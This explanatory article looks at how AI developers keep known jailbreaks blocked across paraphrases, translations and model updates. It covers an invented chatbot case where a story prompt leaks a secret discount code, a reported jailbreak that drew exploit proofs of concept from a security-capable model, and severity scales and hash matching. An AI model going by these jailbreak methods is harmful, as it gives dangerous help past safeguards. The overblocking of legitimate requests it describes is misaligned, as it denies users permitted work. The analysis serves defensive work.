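# Keeping Known Jailbreaks Fixed Across Rewordings and Model Updates

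## What it means for a jailbreak to stay fixed

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system so that it gives help its safeguards should have blocked. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during training to refuse requests that their developer considers dangerous, such as how to build a bomb. A jailbreak surrounds such a request with extra text that gets the model to answer it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank, gives a well-known early case, a passage called "Do Anything Now" that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines the term more broadly to include tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that training sets. But someone who can change the weights doesn't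 need a clever prompt, and discussions of "fixing" a jailbreak are mostly about prompts.

Developers can usually stop a particular jailbreak once they know about it. Keeping it stopped is harder, because a reworded version may still work, or the jailbreak may work again on the next model.

How much a jailbreak matters depends a good deal on how broad it is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a range of jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something it would have refused only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak works on a whole class of forbidden requests.

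Researchers have not agreed on how widely a jailbreak must work to count as universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden help, exceeds 75% in at least one of five fields of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) defines it as consistent success on a majority of the target questions in one field. Yet that paper's main result, that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, concerns attacks that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. An attack that drew detailed answers to six would have counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" and would not have changed that result. Readers therefore learn little from a report of "no universal jailbreaks" unless they know the threshold.

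### Where the safeguards sit

A fix, or patch, is any change to a model or its filters that blocks a known jailbreak or harmful output. The developer can apply one in several places.

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Developers now include jailbreaks in the training material. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

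Classifiers are separate models that judge prompts or answers and can block them. Anthropic's earlier design had one classifier for the prompt and another that read the answer alone. Red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break safeguards to find their weaknesses, showed that attackers could get answers that looked innocent when read without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, and red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per query as in the earlier design.

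Other monitors use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. A simple monitor multiplies these by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model, describes one such system. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new monitors for each one.

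The last layer depends on who is asking. When an account crosses certain risk thresholds, OpenAI sends it to automated review and sometimes to human review. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, so the same prompt may get an answer on one account and a refusal on another.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers increasingly stack these layers, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Stacking also makes "fixed" ambiguous. OpenAI tests jailbreaks against the bare model in one part of its system card and against the model with its safeguards in another, and an attack could easily succeed in the first test and fail in the second. Users are then safe from that attack as long as the outer filters stay in place and keep working. Someone who later loosens a filter, perhaps because it annoys customers, may not know which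 old jailbreaks it was blocking.

### The shop and the discount code

In an invented example, an online shop runs a chat assistant on a language model that it rents from a developer. The assistant's standing instructions contain a staff discount code and an order never to reveal it. Plain requests for the code fail, but a customer discovers that the assistant will include the code in a bedtime story, and he posts his prompt on a forum.

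The shop reads the forum too. It adds a filter that blocks any message containing a few typical phrases from the prompt. It then pastes in the prompt, sees the filter block it, and thinks the problem is fixed.

A week later somebody posts the same request in Portuguese. The filter finds none of its phrases, so the assistant reveals the code. The Portuguese request is a variant, a changed form of a known attack that serves the same purpose, perhaps reworded, translated or re-encoded. The filter has also been blocking requests from parents who want to buy storybooks. Blocking legitimate requests is called overblocking, and each such block is a false positive. The shop replaces the filter with a line in the assistant's instructions that forbids the code in stories of any kind and in any language. The model follows the new line, both prompts fail, and the parents can shop again.

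Some months later, the developer retires the model and the shop moves to its successor. The new model is better at nearly everything, but it gives that one line of the instructions less weight, so the original English prompt works again, word for word. This is a regression, the return of a failure that an earlier version had stopped. Nobody at the shop changed the fix, but it depended on how the old model responded to that line.

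The example is easier to deal with than a real jailbreak in one respect, because the shop can always cancel the code. A developer can't cancel dangerous knowledge that a model has learned in training. Whether something needs a fix also depends on what the safeguards were for, and not every developer would count the leak as a jailbreak worth fixing. Anthropic, for example, says that it does not intend to prevent techniques that make Claude reveal its standing instructions, and it publishes those instructions itself.

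### Two ways back

Testers can check a fix in two ways, and a fix can pass either test and fail the other. They try variants of the attack on the same system to see whether any get past the fix, and they rerun the same attack on an updated system to see whether the update has undone the fix.

One reason to worry about jailbreak variants is that there are too many for a developer to block one at a time. Timm and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They mostly rewrote the public prompts before using them because they assumed that companies patch exact texts once they circulate widely, but that the underlying mechanism still works when reworded. The report includes no measurement of how much worse the original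 texts would have done. The rewritten attacks still did well against some models. Combinations chosen by experts produced 385 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so familiar techniques in new wording do not defeat every defence.

Fixes inside the model have the same weakness. Unlearning, for example, tries to remove a behaviour or a piece of knowledge from a trained model. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that an unlearning patch may suppress the behaviour testers see but still let a paraphrased prompt bring some of it out.

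The survey also shows that many events besides a new model can cause a regression, including further training for a narrow task, merging two models, editing the standing instructions and rolling back to an earlier version. Rollbacks are easy to overlook, but they bring back any vulnerabilities the newer version had fixed.

An update can reduce jailbreaks in one field without reducing them in others. Timm and colleagues ran their expert-chosen attacks on two versions of Grok and found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber), the newer model had about as many as the older one or more. We cannot tell from these totals whether any individual jailbreak had disappeared and come back.

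Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, took a jailbreak shared on social media for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it, unaltered, on the successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new model had refused every harmful request that the team put to it directly, but with the old jailbreak attached, the attack succeeded every time. This test doesn't show a regression, because nothing in it suggests that DeepSeek had ever fixed the flaw. DeepSeek needed to make a first repair, whereas a developer with a true regression needs to find out what broke an existing one.

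Developers usually guard against regressions with a method from software engineering, the regression suite, which is a stored set of past failures that they rerun on every new version. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions among the historical jailbreaks it tried. It also tried systematic variations on known attacks, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. When it searched for new techniques, however, it found more jailbreaks, which it then had to patch. A clean run on old attacks is therefore good evidence about those attacks but little evidence about others.

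### An output or a method

Before anyone can test a fix, someone has to define what it should stop. The target may be a particular harmful output, such as the full lyrics of a copyrighted song or a false claim that a named person committed a crime, or it may be a method that draws out many outputs. In the shop example, the discount code is the output and the bedtime story is the method. If the shop blocks every answer that contains the code, the story may still draw out its suppliers' prices, and if it blocks the story, another trick may still get the code.

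*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs that alter a model's activations, defines its repair targets narrowly. Each is one harmful prompt paired with the harmful answer that a particular model gave. The benchmark leaves out vague or half-useful answers because nobody can say for certain whether a patch removed the behaviour in those cases. This makes the before-and-after comparison clear, but a patch can succeed on its pair while the same trick still works for other questions.

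Timm and colleagues separate the two targets by building each attack from a harmful request and the text wrapped around it, so they can run the same wrapping with many requests. The success rate across many requests measures how well a method works. Trying many wrappings on a single request would instead measure how well a developer has blocked an output.

The distinction affects how to read a developer's figures. After researchers at Amazon reported a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and stated that it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. That is a strong result for the reported technique, but it doesn't show how often a different technique would produce the same behaviour.

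Some outputs are also harder to block than others. A filter can look for a lyric because its text is fixed, but a false accusation can be worded in many ways. It can also appear without a jailbreak, because models make mistakes when answering innocent questions. A developer who has promised that a certain falsehood will not reappear therefore has to consider ordinary users as well as attackers.

### The comparison with removed content

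Online platforms have been trying to keep unwanted material from coming back for two decades. Their basic procedure is notice and takedown, in which a platform removes an item after someone reports it. The Digital Services Act now sets the rules for this in the European Union. *Notice and takedown*, a guide by the law firm Law & More, explains that a hosting service is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but must act quickly once it does know, and that a sufficiently detailed notice counts as knowledge. After a takedown, however, another user can upload the same item again. Stay-down is a duty or practice of keeping a removed item, and sometimes its equivalents, from reappearing. European copyright law now in effect requires it of certain large sharing platforms for works that rightsholders identify, while the American copyright statute still relies on notice and takedown.

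Much of this carries over to jailbreaks. Uploaders crop, re-encode and retitle content, so platforms face variants too. They also face false positives. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, argues that when platforms remove material pre-emptively, users have to prove that their content is legitimate. Platforms must also choose between waiting for reports and searching every upload. AI developers face the same choice, and the large ones do some of both. OpenAI runs automated searches for new jailbreaks, and Anthropic has opened a channel for outside researchers to submit theirs.

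The comparison is weaker when it comes to what to search for. A platform has the removed item and can compare each upload with it, often using a hash, a short code computed from the file. A perceptual hash changes little when the file changes little. A model generates new text each time, and two answers to the same question may share almost no sentences. The platform's approach still makes sense for song lyrics, since a reference copy exists. For a jailbreak method, the developer has only a prompt that worked once, which is one example of what should be blocked and a poor guide to what else the method includes.

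A platform that rebuilds its software can keep checking against its collection of removed items. A developer that replaces its model keeps the record of old attacks, but it must rebuild any part of the fix that was in the old weights or in monitors tuned to the old activations. Struppek and colleagues point out that when a developer publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does, no later patch reaches the copies already in use.

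## From a report to a definition of what must be blocked

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A developer who receives a report first has to reproduce the jailbreak. This takes several attempts, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time and a single success or failure could be chance. The reporter may also have used an account with looser safeguards than the developer's test account. The developer then needs to send the same request without the jailbreak, to this model and to others. If another model answers it readily, the jailbreak gives an attacker very little.

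The developer then has to judge how serious the finding is and decide which other attacks count as the same jailbreak. The second decision determines what a fix must block and what testers will later count as a recurrence. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government publicly disagreed about how serious one finding was and what Anthropic had to do about it.

### The report on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was released to the public with much stricter classifiers. Only those safeguards kept ordinary users from using the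 abilities of Mythos 5, so a severe enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would have amounted to a public release of Mythos 5.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past them. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that specialises in handling vulnerability reports, read their paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave several models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. It helped when the researchers asked for repairs instead, and they then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

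Those scripts caused most of the trouble. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns as saying that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", meaning code that demonstrates a flaw. Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model had shown how to exploit a vulnerability. A script that tests a patch often has to attempt the attack, so the same code can also help an intruder get in.

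Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that on Friday 12 June the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. A source familiar with Anthropic told the magazine that the company had heard nothing of a national security threat before then. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different account, carried by Tom's Hardware. He said the government warned Anthropic, but Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Both accounts may be true, because the 90-minute demand could be the warning Sacks described.

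The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an "is-informed" letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had not put the order through an interagency review, and that its under secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the law did not require one.

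### Two views of the risk

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the government's reason in his letter to Amodei. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Officials seem to have worried less about the particular flaws in Amazon's paper than about the failure of Fable's classifiers, because if a fairly simple change of request could defeat the classifiers once, something else might too. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have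 come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, calling the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only verbal evidence. The demonstration it had reviewed involved a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. But it argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over findings like this one would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

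Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested the claim that Fable had given the researchers something other models could not. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who had spoken to technical staff involved, also told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

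This is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. It addresses the government's worry less directly, because the flaws in the test were easy enough for Haiku to exploit. Comparing models on those flaws can't show whether the same approach would have led Fable to find harder ones. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities. It also says that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

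### The new classifier and the return

Moussouris thought that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour. She argued that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model that declines them becomes worse at repairing bugs and checking patches. Anthropic still described the behaviour as routine defensive work, but trained a classifier that blocks it over 99% of the time. When the classifier fails, Anthropic expects any information that gets through to lack the detail an attacker would need.

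When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had just found could do everything in Amazon's report. The fix stops Fable from doing the task, but Opus 4.8 may still do it for the user. This makes sense if the aim is to guard what only Fable can do, but it would be odd if anyone believed the original outputs were dangerous in themselves.

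The false positives affected programmers, and Anthropic said it would work on reducing them. A columnist for the law firm Steptoe found Fable "even touchier than before" on its return, but that is one person's impression. The refusals the columnist describes were over pharmaceutical patents. They had begun before the withdrawal and probably have little to do with a classifier for code.

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear at that point how the original concerns had been resolved. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. In return,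 by Steptoe's account, Anthropic promised to search for weaknesses in its own security, to tell the government about misuse and to consult it about later releases.

### Putting a number on severity

Part of the difficulty was that developers and officials had no shared way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. Shortly after the return, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

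An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models. The score falls if the output is so unreliable that only an expert could pick out the useful parts.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
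- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score zero.

Assessors can raise the level above the one set by the total if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it: a single output may be serious enough to require a response, the developer may have no quick way to fix the flaw, or the jailbreak may combine with other open findings into something worse. Assessors need this option because a low total can hide a severe danger. For example, a narrow, unreliable technique that found one critical flaw in widely used software would score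 low on breadth and ease, but it would still need a prompt response.

The rule against lowering the level also stops a developer from downgrading its own result afterwards. It gives less protection earlier, when somebody still has to choose the four scores. Capability gain matters most here, because a zero on that axis ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0, whatever the other three scores would have been.

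Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone jailbroke a model today and got it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner already detects the flaw. Scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 even if the prompt were widely shared and worked on the first attempt. Anthropic would have rated the same jailbreak as more severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could have found the flaw then. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the example of a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which is rated CJS-4.

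Going by Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, the Amazon finding would also score zero for capability gain, and the assessment would stop there. That probably wouldn't have ended the argument in June. Anthropic was judging what the jailbreak had produced, while officials seem to have been judging what it might produce next from a model with the abilities of Mythos. The breadth score is meant to capture some of that difference, but an assessor who gives zero for capability gain doesn't go on to score breadth.

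A jailbreak's score can also go out of date. It falls as other tools match the model's abilities, and it may rise when the developer moves to a stronger model, because the same jailbreak then gives access to more. A developer that rated a jailbreak harmless on one model would be wise to score it again on the next.

CNAS proposed four axes of its own on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. Two correspond fairly closely to Anthropic's: "unlocks", which is how dangerous the released content is, allowing for what people could get elsewhere, and "diffusion", which is how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. A third, "universality", is broader than Anthropic's breadth because it includes jailbreaks that work across unrelated fields, such as cyber offence and biological weapons, while Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity.

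The fourth CNAS axis, "depth", has no counterpart in Anthropic's scale. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single exchange from one that survives a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. CNAS reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute had a single-exchange jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, but took days to extend it to longer work by AI agents. Serious attacks on computer systems usually take many steps, so the single-exchange jailbreak alone would have been of limited use to an intruder.

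CNAS gives no formula for combining its axes and is mainly concerned with who does the assessing. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to take in reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models and then judge the severity. That would make variants part of the first response to a report, and the developer would no longer be the only judge of its own flaw. The government would then base its response on the assessment, with options ranging from a simple patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. In June, the Commerce Department's order had the effect of cutting off public access three days after Fable's release.

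Other groups have since taken up the idea of a common scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. Those teams use a separate system, EPSS, to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, whereas Anthropic's total combines harm and likelihood. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

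### Four definitions of the same jailbreak

A severity score applies to one finding, but a fix also has to cover that finding's variants. How many variants there are depends on what counts as the same jailbreak, which a developer could define in at least four ways.

Under the narrowest definition, **the same text**, a jailbreak has come back only if the original prompt works again word for word. A computer can apply this test without judgement, and the test will almost never catch an innocent user. It catches people who copy a prompt from a forum, and it is a sensible first check after a model update, but anyone can evade it by changing a few words. The online shop that blocked phrases from a customer's bedtime-story prompt was using something close to this definition when the Portuguese version got through.

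A definition based on **the same meaning** covers paraphrases and translations, including the Portuguese one. It still misses a customer who gets the discount code by asking for a crossword instead of a story. It also misses someone who reuses the original story prompt to ask for the suppliers' prices, because asking for prices doesn't mean the same as asking for a code.

Both story prompts do fall under **the same method**, which covers every attack that works by the same trick, whatever it asks for. This is closer to what people usually mean by fixing a jailbreak. But somebody has to decide what the trick is, perhaps from only one working prompt. If the shop decides that the trick is "asking for a story", it blocks the parents who want storybooks. Amazon's technique is a harder case, because the general method was to ask for repairs where the model had refused a review, and programmers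 routinely ask for repairs.

The last definition, **the same harmful capability**, covers every way of getting the forbidden help, including ways nobody has thought of yet. It comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is very hard to meet. Testing cannot show that every route is closed, and legitimate users often want the same capability, as security teams do with proofs of concept. The definition can also be too narrow, because a developer that stops a trick from yielding help with cyberattacks may leave the same trick working for chemistry.

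Anthropic used more than one of these definitions for Fable. It trained the new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, which is a definition by capability, though a small one. The figure of over 99% applies to the reported technique, which is a definition by method.

Anthropic also defines the harmful capability by comparison with other models. It wants Fable to refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and is content in principle for it to find the rest. This definition is reasonable in theory, but a classifier cannot apply it exactly, because it often has to decide about a request before anyone knows how obscure the flaw in the code is. Anthropic therefore also blocks a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin, which accounts for some of what users experience as overblocking.

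A developer probably needs several definitions. The exact text is useful for rerunning old attacks on a new model, the method is a workable target for a fix, and the capability is the measure of whether the fix has achieved anything. The developer should write these definitions down before testing begins. Otherwise, when a variant gets through, the developer can always call it a new jailbreak and report that the old one is still fixed.

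### What a court may order a platform to find

European judges have faced a similar choice about defamation. In 2016 a Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens' policy on refugees, with a comment that called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, the party's leader in parliament, a "lousy traitor of the people" and a "corrupt oaf" and described the Greens as a fascist party. An Austrian court ordered Facebook to stop publishing the comment, and Facebook blocked the post in Austria. The courts still had to decide whether such an order could also cover other people's posts that said the same thing or nearly the same thing.

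The EU's E-Commerce Directive forbids member states to make hosting services monitor everything their users store. Austria's supreme court asked the EU Court of Justice how this limits removal orders. In October 2019, the Court held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18) that a national court may order a host to remove identical copies of illegal content, whoever posts them. The directive allows this because searching for an item that a court has already found illegal is monitoring in a specific case.

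The Court also allowed orders against "equivalent" content. It reasoned that content is illegal because of its message, not its exact wording. If an order covered only the exact words, users could evade it with small changes, and the victim would have to go back to court for each new version. But the message must remain essentially unchanged, and the order must identify specific elements to look for, such as the name of the person and the circumstances of the infringement. Above all, differences in wording must not require the host to make an "independent assessment" of the content. The Court thought that hosts could comply with orders within these limits by using automated search tools.

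This is the definition by same meaning, restricted to cases where a machine can recognise the meaning without exercising judgement. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, had wanted a narrower rule that extended orders to equivalent content only when it came from the user who posted the original.

Critics doubted that automated tools could do what the Court expected. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in *Facebook Filters, Fundamental Rights, and the CJEU's Glawischnig-Piesczek Ruling* (2020) that filters can't tell when the same words appear in a new and lawful context. A newspaper might quote the insult in a report on the case, or a supporter might repeat it to condemn it. Those users had no part in the proceedings, and the judgment pays little attention to their freedom of expression. Deciding whether a reworded message is "essentially unchanged"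 also looks like an assessment in itself. Some hosts may read the rule as covering little more than near-copies, while others may remove anything similar because they fear penalties.

The limit on independent assessment doesn't apply very well to jailbreaks. It exists partly so that a private company doesn't have to judge its users' speech, but an AI developer's classifiers already assess every exchange they see, and would be useless against new wording if they didn't. The requirement to name specific elements applies better. By Anthropic's account, the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the national security concern. The administration had demanded that the company fix "the jailbreak", and Anthropic had to work out whether that meant Amazon's prompts, the trick of asking for repairs, or any request that might lead Fable to write an exploit.

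## Blocking by matching: hashes, fingerprints and similar wording

The automated search tools that the EU Court of Justice had in mind mostly work by comparing each upload with a list of removed items. This kind of fix needs the fewest resources because nobody has to train a model. The online shop used a crude form of matching when it blocked phrases from the bedtime-story prompt. Anyone who builds such a filter has to decide what to compare and how much difference to tolerate.

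### Exact and perceptual hashes

Comparing whole files would be slow, so platforms compare hashes. With an exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, identical files always produce the same code, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Searching for an exact hash is very fast. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by researchers at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, notes that a computer can rule out 99.6% of MD5 codes after reading their first eight bits.

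But files often change slightly, even when nobody intends it. A messaging service may convert a picture to another format when sending it. The new file looks the same to a viewer, but its exact hash no longer matches.

A perceptual hash depends on how a picture looks. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, count more than 70 companies that use PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009. Microsoft keeps its workings confidential. PDQ is easier to follow, since Facebook (now Meta) gave away the code, as Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced. Documentation on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software packages, lists the steps:

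1. PDQ shrinks the picture to at most 512 pixels on each side and turns it grey.
2. It smooths the result and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64 values.
3. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. PDQ keeps 256 of the broadest.
4. For each of those 256 values, PDQ writes a 1 if the value is above their median and a 0 if it isn't.

The PDQ hash is a string of 256 bits that records the broad arrangement of light and dark in an image. Compression and resizing mostly affect fine detail, which PDQ discards. PDQ also gives each image a quality score, so a platform can ignore nearly blank images, whose hashes mean very little.

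### Counting the differing bits

A computer compares two perceptual hashes by counting the positions at which they differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. For example, a listed picture might have the 16-bit hash 1011 0010 1110 0100, and a new upload might have 1011 0110 1110 0101, which differs in two places. A third picture with the hash 0010 1011 0111 1100 differs from the listed one in seven places, which is about what chance would produce, since two unrelated strings of bits differ in about half their positions. If the platform blocks pictures at a distance of two or less, it blocks the upload and lets the third picture through.

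Two unrelated PDQ hashes differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, and PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of about 30 or less as a match. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, measured what ordinary edits do to that distance. They altered 250,000 photographs in several ways and compared each altered copy with its original. Converted from fractions into bits, their averages for PDQ are:

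| Change to the photograph | Average number of differing bits |
|---|---|
| Heavy compression | 2 |
| Enlargement | 6 |
| Small thumbnail | 18 |
| Small watermark | 26 |
| Cropped edges | 83 |
| Added border | 101 |
| A different photograph altogether | 128 |

At a threshold of 30, a platform would catch nearly all the compressed and enlarged copies and more than half of the watermarked ones, but almost none of the cropped ones. Dalins and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 226,000 illegal images that police had seized in ten investigations. PDQ matched 99.96% of the images after a change of format but missed just over half of them after the team added a large, opaque logo.

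Loosening the threshold to 83 bits would catch about half of the cropped copies, but it would also produce more false matches. In McKeown and Buchanan's data, unrelated photographs differ by 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 bits. If the distances followed a bell curve exactly, a random photograph would come within 83 bits of any one listed image about three times in 100 million. Because the platform compares every upload with every image on its list, roughly one innocent upload in a hundred would match something if the list held 330,000 images.

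A threshold of 101 bits would catch half of the bordered copies, but the average innocent upload would match about 200 listed images, so the filter would block almost everything. At 30 bits, the curve predicts essentially no accidental matches. Real photographs deviate slightly from the curve. The closest pair among 50 million random comparisons differed in only 10 bits, probably because they were two shots of the same scene.

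A platform can also keep the same threshold and prepare images before comparing them, for example by stripping borders from uploads or storing a separate hash for each orientation of a listed image. Dalins and colleagues tried such extra hashes on cropped images. The nearest hash still differed by about 57 bits on average, so a platform would have needed a threshold of nearly 60, which would have slowed searches and produced more false positives.

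Two studies of NeuralHash, which Apple designed in 2021 to find known images of child abuse, seem to disagree about how well it handles edited images. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) reports that it coped with compression and colour changes but not with many other basic edits. McKeown and Buchanan found it the least affected by edits of the six hashes they tested. In their tests, cropping changed about 6 of NeuralHash's 96 bits on average, but only about 1% of cropped images kept exactly the same hash. A system that requires identical hashes would therefore miss nearly all the cropped images, while one that allows ten differing bits would catch most of them. This difference in tolerance probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies.

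Anybody might make these edits, but Madden and colleagues tested deliberate attacks, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image to change its hash. Such attacks usually succeeded in earlier studies, but those studies often allowed visible damage to the image or millions of attempts. With tighter limits on both, Madden and colleagues got at most 1% of images past PDQ, 28% past NeuralHash and 92% past PhotoDNA. They conclude that all three are notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the PhotoDNA result. They also counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the hash. For PDQ that means 77 bits, but a change of 31 bits would be enough to evade a filter with a threshold of 30. Their 1% may therefore understate how many images would have got past a real filter.

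### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The broadcast drew fewer than 200 views, and the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. Before Facebook learned of the video, someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, by Facebook vice president Rosen (2019), reports that in the first 24 hours the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the video at upload and removed about 300,000 more that had already appeared. Facebook therefore stopped roughly four in five copies at upload, but the true share is probably lower because these figures include only copies it found. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* showed that videos of the attack were still on the site a year later, although Facebook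 had by then reported removing 4.5 million pieces of related content.

Facebook's matching missed so many copies because people kept changing the video. One group kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Many others made variants without meaning to, by filming a television or recording their own screen, and websites cut the footage into new formats. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Rosen contrasts this with official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, which matching had handled well because news channels don't rebroadcast it and few people outside a committed core share it.

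Even so, 1.5 million copies of 800 versions averages nearly 2,000 copies per version. Most people who spread the video were passing on a file that someone else had made. Each time Facebook added a version to its list, it could expect to block many more uploads of it, so the list was worth keeping even though it was always out of date.

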